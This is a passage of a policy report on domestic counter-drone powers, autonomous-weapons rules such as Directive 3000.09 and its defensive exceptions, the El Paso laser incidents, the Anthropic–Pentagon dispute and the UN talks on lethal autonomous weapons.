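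Operators usually have more time to decide in peacetime than in war. A small drone that flies at 15 m/s and first appears 1.5 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, so an operator who takes five seconds to approve a shot uses a twentieth of that time. A surprise attack from close by is an exception because it leaves less time. In June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, and officials in other countries took this as a warning about their own bases. If 20 drones left a truck 1 km from a base at 20 m/s, the defenders would have 50 seconds, enough to approve only ten shots one at a time at five seconds each.

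### Ways to stop a drone, by the harm they do

The table runs roughly from the least physical danger to bystanders to the most.

| Means | Harm to bystanders | What can safely run by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | No physical harm, though radio receivers can collect private data | Nearly everything, if a person decides how to respond to an alarm |
| Taking over the radio link | Low, because the operator can land the drone at a chosen spot | Takeover of known models, with authorised drones on an exempt list |
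| Nets | Low if the net holds the drone or a parachute lowers it | Aiming, and perhaps firing inside a fenced, empty area |
| Jamming | The drone may land, fly home or drift, and others may lose radio or GPS | Short bursts on narrow frequencies, away from aircraft |
| Interceptor drones that ram | Two drones may fall instead of one | The chase, with a person's order before impact |
| Microwaves | Every vulnerable drone in the beam may fall at once, and other electronics may fail | A cut-off when anything friendly enters the beam |
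| Lasers | The drone falls, possibly on fire, and the beam continues past it | A cut-off when an aircraft is near or behind the target |
| Guns | Bullets that miss can land kilometres away | Hold-fire arcs over roads, buildings and flight paths |

Which countermeasure is safest depends on where it is used. A laser over empty desert may endanger fewer people than a jammer beside a runway. A net does little good if the drone carries a bomb that explodes when it lands.

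Taking over a drone's radio link is the physically gentlest method, but it intrudes most on privacy because it means intercepting the drone's communications. It also fails against a drone that flies without a link. Jamming raises objections from other users of the radio spectrum. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider four counter-drone decisions. Among other things, it argues that one departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

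Automating the takeover or jamming of drones carries less risk than automating lasers or guns, because nobody can undo the damage from a laser or gunfire. If software wrongly takes over a news crew's drone, an operator can hand back control. If it wrongly jams the drone, the drone may still return home.

### Who may act in the United States

Three groups have the power to stop drones over the United States, and the published texts differ in how much they require of the person who acts.

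| Who acts | Authority | Who judges the threat | Automatic engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military installations | A statute on protecting certain sites, with guidance of December 2025 | The commander | Public summaries of the guidance do not mention it |
| Justice and Homeland Security departments | A 2018 law that Congress widened in 2025 | The departments' own personnel | The statute does not mention it |
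| State and local police and prison officers | The SAFER SKIES Act of 2025 and a rule of July 2026 | A certified operator | The rule excludes it, because the operator must personally give the command |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the military guidance on 8 December 2025, replacing about ten older memoranda. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), states that the guidance was deliberately written without "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders more flexibility. Commanders may consider every available means of stopping a drone. They had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases, so rules may differ between bases.

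The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* reports that commanders may now act beyond the fence of their installation, which they generally could not do before. The guidance also counts unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat and lets trained contractors operate counter-drone equipment. JIATF-401 is the joint task force that Hegseth set up in 2025 to coordinate counter-drone work.

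The police rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Purpose and scope*, is much stricter. It requires a trained person near the scene to judge in real time that a particular drone poses a credible threat. A record of earlier intrusions at the same place is not enough. The operator must use the least disruptive means that will work, and must not act if falling debris or danger to aircraft would be worse than the threat.

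The certified operator must also carry out the action personally, and supervising someone without a certificate does not count. The rule therefore does not allow an operator to switch on an automatic mode and watch. Approving action against drones as a group would also be difficult, since the operator needs a current reason to consider each one dangerous.

A police chief can order the operator to hold fire but cannot order a shot that the operator considers unjustified. Contractors may maintain police equipment but may not operate it against a drone, even if they are allowed to bring down drones at an army base.

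Few police officers can use these powers yet. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. Agencies normally give 30 days' notice of an operation, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). This works better for planned events, such as a football final, than for unexpected drones, although a fixed site such as a prison can have a standing plan for up to a year.

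Police must tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating a system that can stop drones. An airliner approaching at 250 km/h covers about 20 km in that time, so the notice could arrive after the aircraft has passed. Coordination before the operation therefore protects the airliner more than the notice does.

Two later Pentagon directives aim to get equipment into use faster. A memorandum dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October directs officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum covers safety reviews, radio frequencies and software approval. A corrected version of 5 November orders officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy'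 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

As reported, these directives do not remove a person from the decision to fire, but they put pressure on weapons safety reviewers, who must explain why they refuse a request. The Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons also applies to military systems.

### El Paso and Fort Hancock

In February 2026, two laser engagements in Texas showed how far coordination lagged behind the technology. The Pentagon had lent a laser to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which used it near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso's airport. A US official told NPR that CBP had fired at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone, but that the object now appeared to be a party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026).

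The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, had planned to discuss its concerns about the laser with the Pentagon on 20 February, but the military used it without the agency's approval, officials told DW. Internal emails seen by The New York Times suggest that an FAA lawyer had warned for several days that the agency would close the airspace unless the military stopped using the laser without coordination. The Pentagon replied that it would continue.

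Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within about 19 km of El Paso without warning the city, the airport or the hospitals. It said the closure would last ten days, but reopened the airspace less than eight hours later. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, according to *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026). Medical flights had to divert, some to Las Cruces, about 70 km away.

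Accounts of the target still conflict. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the closure was a response to a cartel drone and that authorities had "neutralized" the threat. El Paso's representative in Congress, Veronica Escobar, said this was not what Congress had been told. Funk and Toropin later wrote that the laser had hit nothing, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that CBP shot down an object later identified as Mylar balloons. The government has published no evidence that would show which account is correct.

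About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 80 km south-east of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to CBP. The agency had launched it without telling the military task force at the border. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. CBS dates the shot to Wednesday 25 February and the Associated Press to the next day. The FAA extended an existing flight restriction, but no commercial flights were affected.

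A person decided to fire both times. The government hasn't said how often it used lasers at the border without incident, so the error rate can't be calculated from these two mistakes. The mistakes show that people can misidentify a target even when it moves slowly and they have plenty of time.

The agencies also disagreed about who had final authority. The military must formally notify the FAA when it acts against a drone in American airspace. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, told a Senate hearing that the law requires coordination with the FAA but not its approval. Under that interpretation, the FAA's strongest remedy is to close the airspace, as it did at El Paso.

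### A machine that can refuse to fire

In March 2026, the FAA joined a test of an army laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired at part of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds from the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials reported that the part was undamaged. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether this would stop the laser from firing.

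The laser shuts off automatically when it detects signals from aircraft. It once shut down unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, many kilometres away. Colonel Scott McLellan of JIATF-401 told DefenseScoop that "you almost have to force it to fire".

The automatic cut-off can only block a shot that a person has ordered, unlike ship guns that fire automatically while a person watches. Blocking a shot unnecessarily may let a drone through, but in peacetime most drones are harmless and the operator can usually try again. The cut-off is therefore a good choice over a working airport but a poor one for a base under heavy attack. An attacker could also try to trigger it with a false aircraft signal.

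The cut-off would probably not have prevented the mistake at El Paso, because a balloon transmits nothing. It also does not protect a light aircraft with a broken transponder or none. Whether the cut-off would have saved the CBP drone depends on what signals the drone was sending. A shared list of authorised flights could have protected the drone more reliably. The police rule requires something similar, because someone must track known aircraft nearby and tell the operator about them before any action.

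On 10 April, the two agencies announced that the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft" if operators used proper safety controls (FAA, 2026). Their agreement allows advance approval to use the laser under defined conditions, which should reduce emergency closures (Small Wars Journal, *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace*, 2026). The agencies did not release the agreement's text, so outsiders cannot check those conditions.

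In November, five departments signed a broader agreement under which the FAA will quickly review proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it considers the protection inadequate. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reports that the departments did not publish this agreement either.

### Poland and the European airports

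Europe has faced both stray military drones and unexplained sightings near airports. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s fired air-to-air missiles at them, and the Polish government reported shooting down three or four. Many of the drones investigators recovered were unarmed decoys that each cost a small fraction of the price of a missile.

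Something also struck a house in the village of Wyryki, in eastern Poland, damaging the roof but hurting nobody. The government at first attributed the damage to the drone attack. After the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had failed and hit the house, Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister responsible for the security services, said everything indicated that a Polish aircraft had fired the missile. Although the shot was justified, it was probably more dangerous to the house than an unarmed decoy would have been.

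Three days later, Romanian F-16 pilots followed a Russian drone that had crossed the border. They had permission to shoot it down but, according to the defence minister, decided that the risk to people below was too high. The drone flew back towards Ukraine. An automatic mode could have made the same choice only if someone had given it a map of where people were and a limit on acceptable risk.

The airport closures began on 22 September, when drone sightings stopped flights at Copenhagen for almost four hours and at Oslo for about three. Danish police decided not to shoot because passengers, parked aircraft and fuel stores were close by. Munich stopped flights on two consecutive evenings in early October, and Brussels stopped them in November. Authorities often could not establish who had flown the drones, and they never publicly confirmed some of the sightings. Balloons carrying smuggled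 cigarettes from Belarus caused several closures at Vilnius in October.

Governments responded by authorizing more people to order drones shot down. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament gave the army broader powers to shoot down drones that enter its airspace illegally. Britain announced in October that it would give soldiers new powers against drones near military bases. The German cabinet approved a bill that month to let federal police shoot drones down, and later that autumn backed a larger role for the armed forces in helping the police.

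Germany's constitution restricts what soldiers may do at home, so the government framed the military's role as assistance to the police. In 2006, the country's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because killing the passengers would violate their dignity. That objection does not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board, but it would apply if a weapon misidentified an occupied light aircraft as a drone, so identification matters legally as well as practically. None of these governments presented its new powers as permission for software to fire without a person's order.

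### The case for speed and the case for caution

Officials who want faster action worry that one drone could cause a disaster. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters in November that the government was planning for drones carrying explosive, biological or chemical payloads, and for a harmless object that could start a stampede at a large event. Adam Scher, the JIATF-401 spokesman, told Vincent that the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy "when faced with a fast-moving threat".

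The number of sightings supports the case for better defences. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern US border in the last half of 2024, or about 150 a day. But at the time of the El Paso closure, there was no record of a cartel drone attack inside the United States. Most of the drones were probably being used to carry drugs or watch border patrols, which are crimes but seldom justify the risk of wreckage falling on a street.

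Much of the delay officials complain about also occurs long before a drone appears. An agency can wait months for a radio frequency or a safety review, which is longer than any operator will take to approve a shot. Shortening those reviews could make a defence ready sooner while still leaving the decision to fire with a person, provided the reviewers have enough time to find faults.

Aviation regulators and pilots worry about the effects of jamming and lasers on other aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, has supported counter-drone systems provided they do not interfere with aircraft. After the Texas incidents, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate committee on aviation, said it should be possible to stop hostile drones and protect civil aircraft at the same time, but that coordination had fallen far short.

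Civil liberties groups object to the surveillance as well as the force. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2018 law because it let federal agencies intercept drone communications and destroy drones without a warrant, and could affect journalists who film the government. This concern is more pressing near bases because the military counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. A classifier can learn to recognise a drone hovering near a fence, but not whether its operator is a spy, a reporter or a neighbour taking photographs.

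The police rule addresses some of these objections. Officers may not treat reporting, protest or other activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat. They must generally delete intercepted communications within 180 days and keep a searchable record of their actions for at least six years. Anyone who knowingly skips the required coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring. These protections do not cover federal agencies or military bases, which follow their own rules.

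### When automatic engagement at home might be acceptable

Existing arrangements allow some decisions to be approved in advance. The FAA can issue a standing determination for a particular technology, place and type of airspace, so that police who stay within its conditions need not coordinate each operation separately. The April laser agreement works similarly. Under both, a weapon is approved for use in a given setting, but a person still decides on each shot.

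The argument for going further is strongest at a military base under a sudden attack by many drones, where it resembles the old argument for automatic guns on ships. It depends on several conditions:

- Civil aircraft have left the area, and air traffic control has confirmed it.
- The defenders' own drones are on the ground or send a signal that blocks the shot.
- Nobody is underneath, or the means used can bring a drone down safely.
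- The drones are arriving too fast for a person to approve them even as a group.
- A named commander has switched the mode on for minutes, and it switches itself off afterwards.

Against the 20 drones launched from a truck, a single 15-second approval for the whole group would leave 35 of the 50 seconds to act. That may be enough for a microwave weapon, but not for a laser that needs several seconds per drone. With a microwave weapon, the base therefore might not need an automatic mode. It would also have to close its airspace before the attack, since no airliner can leave the area in 50 seconds.

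Defenders cannot meet the condition about people underneath at a full stadium, however fast the attack is, unless they can take control of the drones and land them elsewhere. An airport can meet the condition about civil aircraft only by stopping its flights, which may be the drone operator's only aim.

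## What the rules allow defensive systems to do

A commander who switches on an automatic mode also has to follow national rules on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and later rewrote as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but some may select and fire at targets without further input once a person has activated them. Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official maintained in June 2026 that it has always kept a human operator "in the loop", which the text does not require.

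### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. An autonomous weapon is called operator-supervised if its operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

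Under these definitions, a weapon fired with the group approvals described earlier is semi-autonomous only if the operator selects a specific group, meaning a discrete set such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An operator who approves fire at 30 listed drones has selected such a group, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous. A type of aircraft is not a specific group, so the weapon is acting autonomously if the operator approves fire at every Shahed that appears in the next ten minutes.

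Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. Under that definition, software may find, track and rank targets and steer the weapon in its last seconds of flight, as long as an operator chooses the target. If the weapon locks on only after launch, its crew needs procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen target. That would be difficult in a sky crowded with Shaheds and friendly interceptors.

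An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input. They also review the danger to bystanders, the testing, the training and the legal review.

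These reviews happen long before a crew receives the weapon, so exempting a weapon from senior review can bring it into service sooner but doesn't give its operator more time during a raid. If an American crew has to get approval for each shot, that requirement comes from the weapon's design, a commander's order or the rules of engagement.

### The exception for saturation attacks

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes, so they do not qualify, even if a person orders every shot. Another exemption covers jammers and similar devices that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The remaining two exemptions are for defensive uses.

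The older defensive exception covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must protect a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship or vehicle. The newer exception covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The directive's glossary does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". Whether a raid saturates a defence depends on the defence as well as the raid. In the earlier example, 30 slow drones overwhelmed two weapons operating with human approval, but not four. Officials also have to apply the exception based on how they intend to use a weapon, before they know what attacks it will face.

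| Weapon and use | Likely treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed warship | Exempt, as defence of a platform with people on board |
| Automatic gun on an uncrewed boat | Exempt, if an operator supervises it and it engages only materiel targets |
| Interceptor drone sent after a Shahed that an operator chose | Exempt, as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Interceptor drone that chooses its own targets near a staffed base | Exempt, if an operator can stop it and the attack qualifies |
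| Automatic turret protecting a city | Unclear, because a city is not obviously an "installation" |

Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review, and operators need training and a clear way to switch the weapons off. Officials should record why a weapon qualifies, once before development and again before it enters service. The commanders of American forces in each region need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemptions.

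Outsiders can see little of how the Pentagon applies these rules. It told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since passed a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, according to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. But exempt weapons need no waiver, so the provision would not cover them.

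### How the wording changed between 2012 and 2023

The defensive exception in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was narrower in most respects.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may defend | Crewed installations and platforms | The same, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Where the weapon may be | In static defence of the installation, or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, as part of a networked defence |
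| What it may select | Targets other than humans | Materiel targets |
| What kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same, but with no such condition for defending uncrewed vehicles |
| What an urgent waiver can remove | The senior review's requirements, except the legal review | All the senior review's requirements, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

The change from "not humans" to "materiel" makes less difference than it may seem to. A crewed jet is equipment with people inside, and neither version explains how to treat one, although Phalanx and Patriot can both fire at aircraft. Neither version protects a pilot whose aircraft the software misidentifies. In 2003, Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, and both versions would permit it to target missiles. The 2023 directive requires designers to reduce the chance of an "unintended engagement",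 its term for the use of force against something the operators did not mean to target.

Networked defence reflects how air defences now work. The exception can now cover a launcher that is several kilometres from the base it protects and uses a radar somewhere else. It therefore also allows the risks of longer range and shared identity labels described earlier.

Adding uncrewed vehicles changed the purpose of the exception. In 2012, it protected places and platforms with people in them. Since 2023, it has also protected vehicles with nobody on board, and for these the defence doesn't have to be "local" and the attack doesn't have to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, the exception would cover an automatic gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at a single slow drone, even if the operator had several minutes to examine the drone.

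A practical argument for this extension is that an uncrewed boat can face the same swarm as a crewed one, and jamming may prevent a distant operator from approving shots. But the exception covers only weapons that an operator can stop, and jamming that blocks approvals can also block an order to stop firing.

The 2012 version dealt with part of this problem by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version dropped that rule but kept the more general one that a weapon must stop or seek further input if it cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended.

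### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to make the update and required a review of the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

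The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It does not mention saturation attacks or the defensive exceptions. By early December, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version, and no announcement or news report showed whether the Pentagon had met the deadline. It is therefore unclear whether the exceptions have changed.

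An update could widen the older exception by deleting a word such as "local". It could also leave the exceptions unchanged and make the senior review much faster, which would give developers less reason to seek an exemption.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Hegseth a letter with six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Three American F-15Es had gone down over Kuwait three months earlier, apparently hit by Kuwaiti fire. Gallego also asked whether adversaries might provoke accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would restrict American bases or flights. If so, even an accident that killed few people could do lasting military damage.

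Gallego's first question also covered software that only recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so a program that ranks tracks for a crew may fall outside it, even if the crew follows every recommendation. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would bring threat-ranking software under the rules, but the Pentagon would have to decide where such a system begins and ends.

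Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 8 June, *S. 4697* (2026), that would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been pressing for speed. In his November counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, Vincent reported.

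### Anthropic and the 90-second missile

Missile defence also became an example in a dispute over whether an AI company may limit what the military does with its models. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

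Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the Pentagon's case with a scenario in which a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away and a person may be too slow to respond. As under secretary, he is also one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development.

Accounts differ on how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about using Claude for missile defence. A defence official told The Washington Post that Amodei had said the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called that account false, saying it had agreed to missile defence and that all the contract terms it had proposed would have allowed this use. Both sides had an interest in their own version, and no recording is public.

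The arrangement could not have worked as the official described it, because nobody can negotiate a contract in 90 seconds. According to Anthropic, the permission would have been in the contract before any missile appeared, so using it would have caused no delay.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic argued against automatic missile defence. Michael objected to a list of exceptions because the Pentagon could not foresee every use it might need, and he did not want a supplier to decide during a crisis whether to allow unlisted uses. He thought the law and the Pentagon's own policy were the right limits. Anthropic treated missile defence as a use it could permit while keeping its general restriction. Amodei argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might become important for national defence.

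The scenario does not explain what a model like Claude would contribute. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis run on conventional software. A language model might help plan a defence or summarise reports, but those tasks are separate from the decision to fire.

The directive's exception would also cover only part of the scenario. An operator-supervised weapon that protects a staffed base from the missile clearly qualifies. A system that protects the whole United States is harder to call a "local defense" of an installation, so it might need the senior review. The Pentagon could still build or use it if the senior officials approved.

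Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of them, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Neither interim ruling settled what Amodei had said about missile defence or what his company's terms would have allowed.

NSPM-11 then made much of the Pentagon's position general policy. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. By July, people were also debating the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous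 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough, but says people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract that bans "fully autonomous weapons" can have very different effects depending on whether the term includes a supervised missile defence.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, for example by attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

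The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An incoming missile remains a military object throughout its flight, whereas the ICRC's counterexample, a civilian bus that has carried soldiers, may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes.

This distinction suits traditional air defence well. The ICRC's list includes tanks and warships, which have crews, so it implies that automatic fire at a crewed military aircraft could be lawful. The distinction is harder to apply to small drones. Russia builds Shaheds as weapons, but a hobby drone with a grenade attached is arguably military only because of how someone is using it. On a strict reading, a person might have to authorise each shot at such drones, even though they can attack in large numbers.

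Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for limits on how long, where and on what scale autonomous weapons operate, and for human supervision that allows timely intervention. Phalanx on a warship in open sea easily meets most of these conditions, but its supervisor could not intervene in time under the time budget given earlier. A treaty would rule out the gun's main use if it required that a supervisor be able to veto every burst in time, but not if it required only the power to switch off the automatic mode.

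### The UN draft and the November conference

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted possible elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) defines LAWS as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if people set the target parameters beforehand, or if its operators use it only to destroy objects.

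By that definition, Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis are lethal autonomous weapon systems when in automatic mode. The draft has no exemption for air defences, though one clause leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". It would not ban these systems, provided their users can anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require.

Under the draft, states should limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area, operating time and number of engagements, and should be able to deactivate it in good time. Most of these limits resemble the settings of an automatic mode. The number of engagements is harder to limit, because in a saturation attack the enemy decides how many targets there are. If a commander allows 20 engagements and 30 drones arrive, the defence has to stop or get new permission mid-raid. A higher limit avoids this but lets a faulty system fire more shots before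 it has to stop.

Under the 2025 text, states were also to restrict these weapons to "military objects". The ICRC reports that the July 2026 draft omitted the restriction in earlier versions to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted it restored, but still considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

More than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, were ready to start negotiating from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Russia and the United States were among those that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Under existing law, an air defence needs no special exemption, but its users must aim only at military targets, take precautions to avoid harming civilians, and hold fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military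 advantage.

Supporters of a treaty think this leaves gaps in accountability. The law places duties on states and people, and it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine selects the wrong target. The Patriot accidents of 2003 raised that problem because investigators variously blamed the software, the training and one officer.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, but the proposal failed under the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single government block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result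 a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The decision imposes no new limits on air defences. Governments that want to exclude Phalanx or Patriot from a future agreement have until 2028 to propose wording, and they will have to decide whether the exclusion also covers an interceptor drone that selects its own targets.

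## Whether a defensive exception stays contained

A government that exempts an automatic weapon from a treaty or a senior review has a particular use in mind, such as a gun protecting a warship. The exemption stays contained only if later uses resemble that one. Five limits can keep the exemption narrow: what the weapon is for, what it may hit, where it may operate, how long it may fire by itself, and what it may do about an attack. Each limit has loosened at least once, though in some cases the weapons did not choose their own targets.

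| Limit | How it could loosen | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | From defending something to attacking | Russia has fired air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities |
| Target | From missiles and drones to crewed aircraft and boats | A later version of Phalanx can engage small boats |
| Place | From a fixed site to a moving force or a whole country | Since 2023, an exempt launcher may be far from the base it protects |
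| Time | From minutes to always on | Patriot's automatic mode was the default by 2002 |
| Action | From stopping a missile to striking its launcher | In 2024, US forces destroyed Houthi missiles in Yemen before launch and called it self-defence |

Patriot provides the clearest evidence because the automatic mode itself spread. The Army initially advised crews not to use it, but it later became the default.

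Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot could engage crewed aircraft from the start, so a rule restricting automatic fire to uncrewed objects would be new. When the US Navy adapted Phalanx for use against boats, it added an infrared camera so that an operator could identify them.

People chose the targets in the Yemen strikes, but defensive systems already collect much of the information an automatic counterstrike would need. Trophy calculates where a shot came from so that the tank's crew can fire back, and a radar that predicts where a rocket will land can run the same calculation backwards to find the launcher. Permission to destroy rockets is a poor basis for attacking launchers, because a launcher usually has a crew, may stand beside a house and may have moved by the time a weapon arrives.

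### Reuse of defensive weapons and software

Armed forces have often used air-defence missiles for other purposes. American ships fired Standard missiles at an Iranian patrol boat in April 1988. Ukrainian officials said that Russian S-300 missiles killed about 30 people in a convoy of civilian cars near Zaporizhzhia in September 2022. In February 2008, the cruiser USS Lake Erie destroyed a failing American satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, after engineers modified the missile's software and the ship's. These cases show that the hardware is easy to reuse, but because people selected the target each time, they don't show that permission for automatic fire extended to the new uses.

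The evidence that interceptor drones are used against targets other than drones is weaker. Ukraine said that one of its small attack drones hit a Russian Mi-28 helicopter in August 2024, and that a missile from an uncrewed boat shot down a Mi-8 that December. Neither weapon was an interceptor drone of the kind used against Shaheds, although a fast interceptor could plausibly reach a helicopter too. A pilot could also dive an interceptor into a truck, but ordinary attack drones are cheaper. Regular use of interceptors against ground targets is therefore possible but not established.

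Attack drones already had image recognition, so it did not have to spread to them from interceptors. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, Tan writes, operators chose the targets, but the drones could continue after losing their radio link, recognise aircraft and prioritise among them. SkyFall counted its first AI-assisted interceptions about five months later.

Developers can still move parts of the software between interceptors and ground-attack drones. A program that keeps an object in the centre of a camera image and steers towards it works much the same way whether the object is a Shahed or a truck. The classifier that recognises the object transfers less easily, because training it on thousands of videos of drones against the sky does little to help it recognise vehicles under trees. A developer would need new training data, but could keep the camera, the computer and the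 steering program.

Shared purchasing makes this kind of reuse more likely. Williams (July 2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered a single manager for the Pentagon's unmanned "offensive and defensive systems". This could save money on common parts. It does not change who may authorise an attack, but the people responsible for the defensive version of a program may also have an offensive customer for it.

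### Software that assigns targets across many weapons

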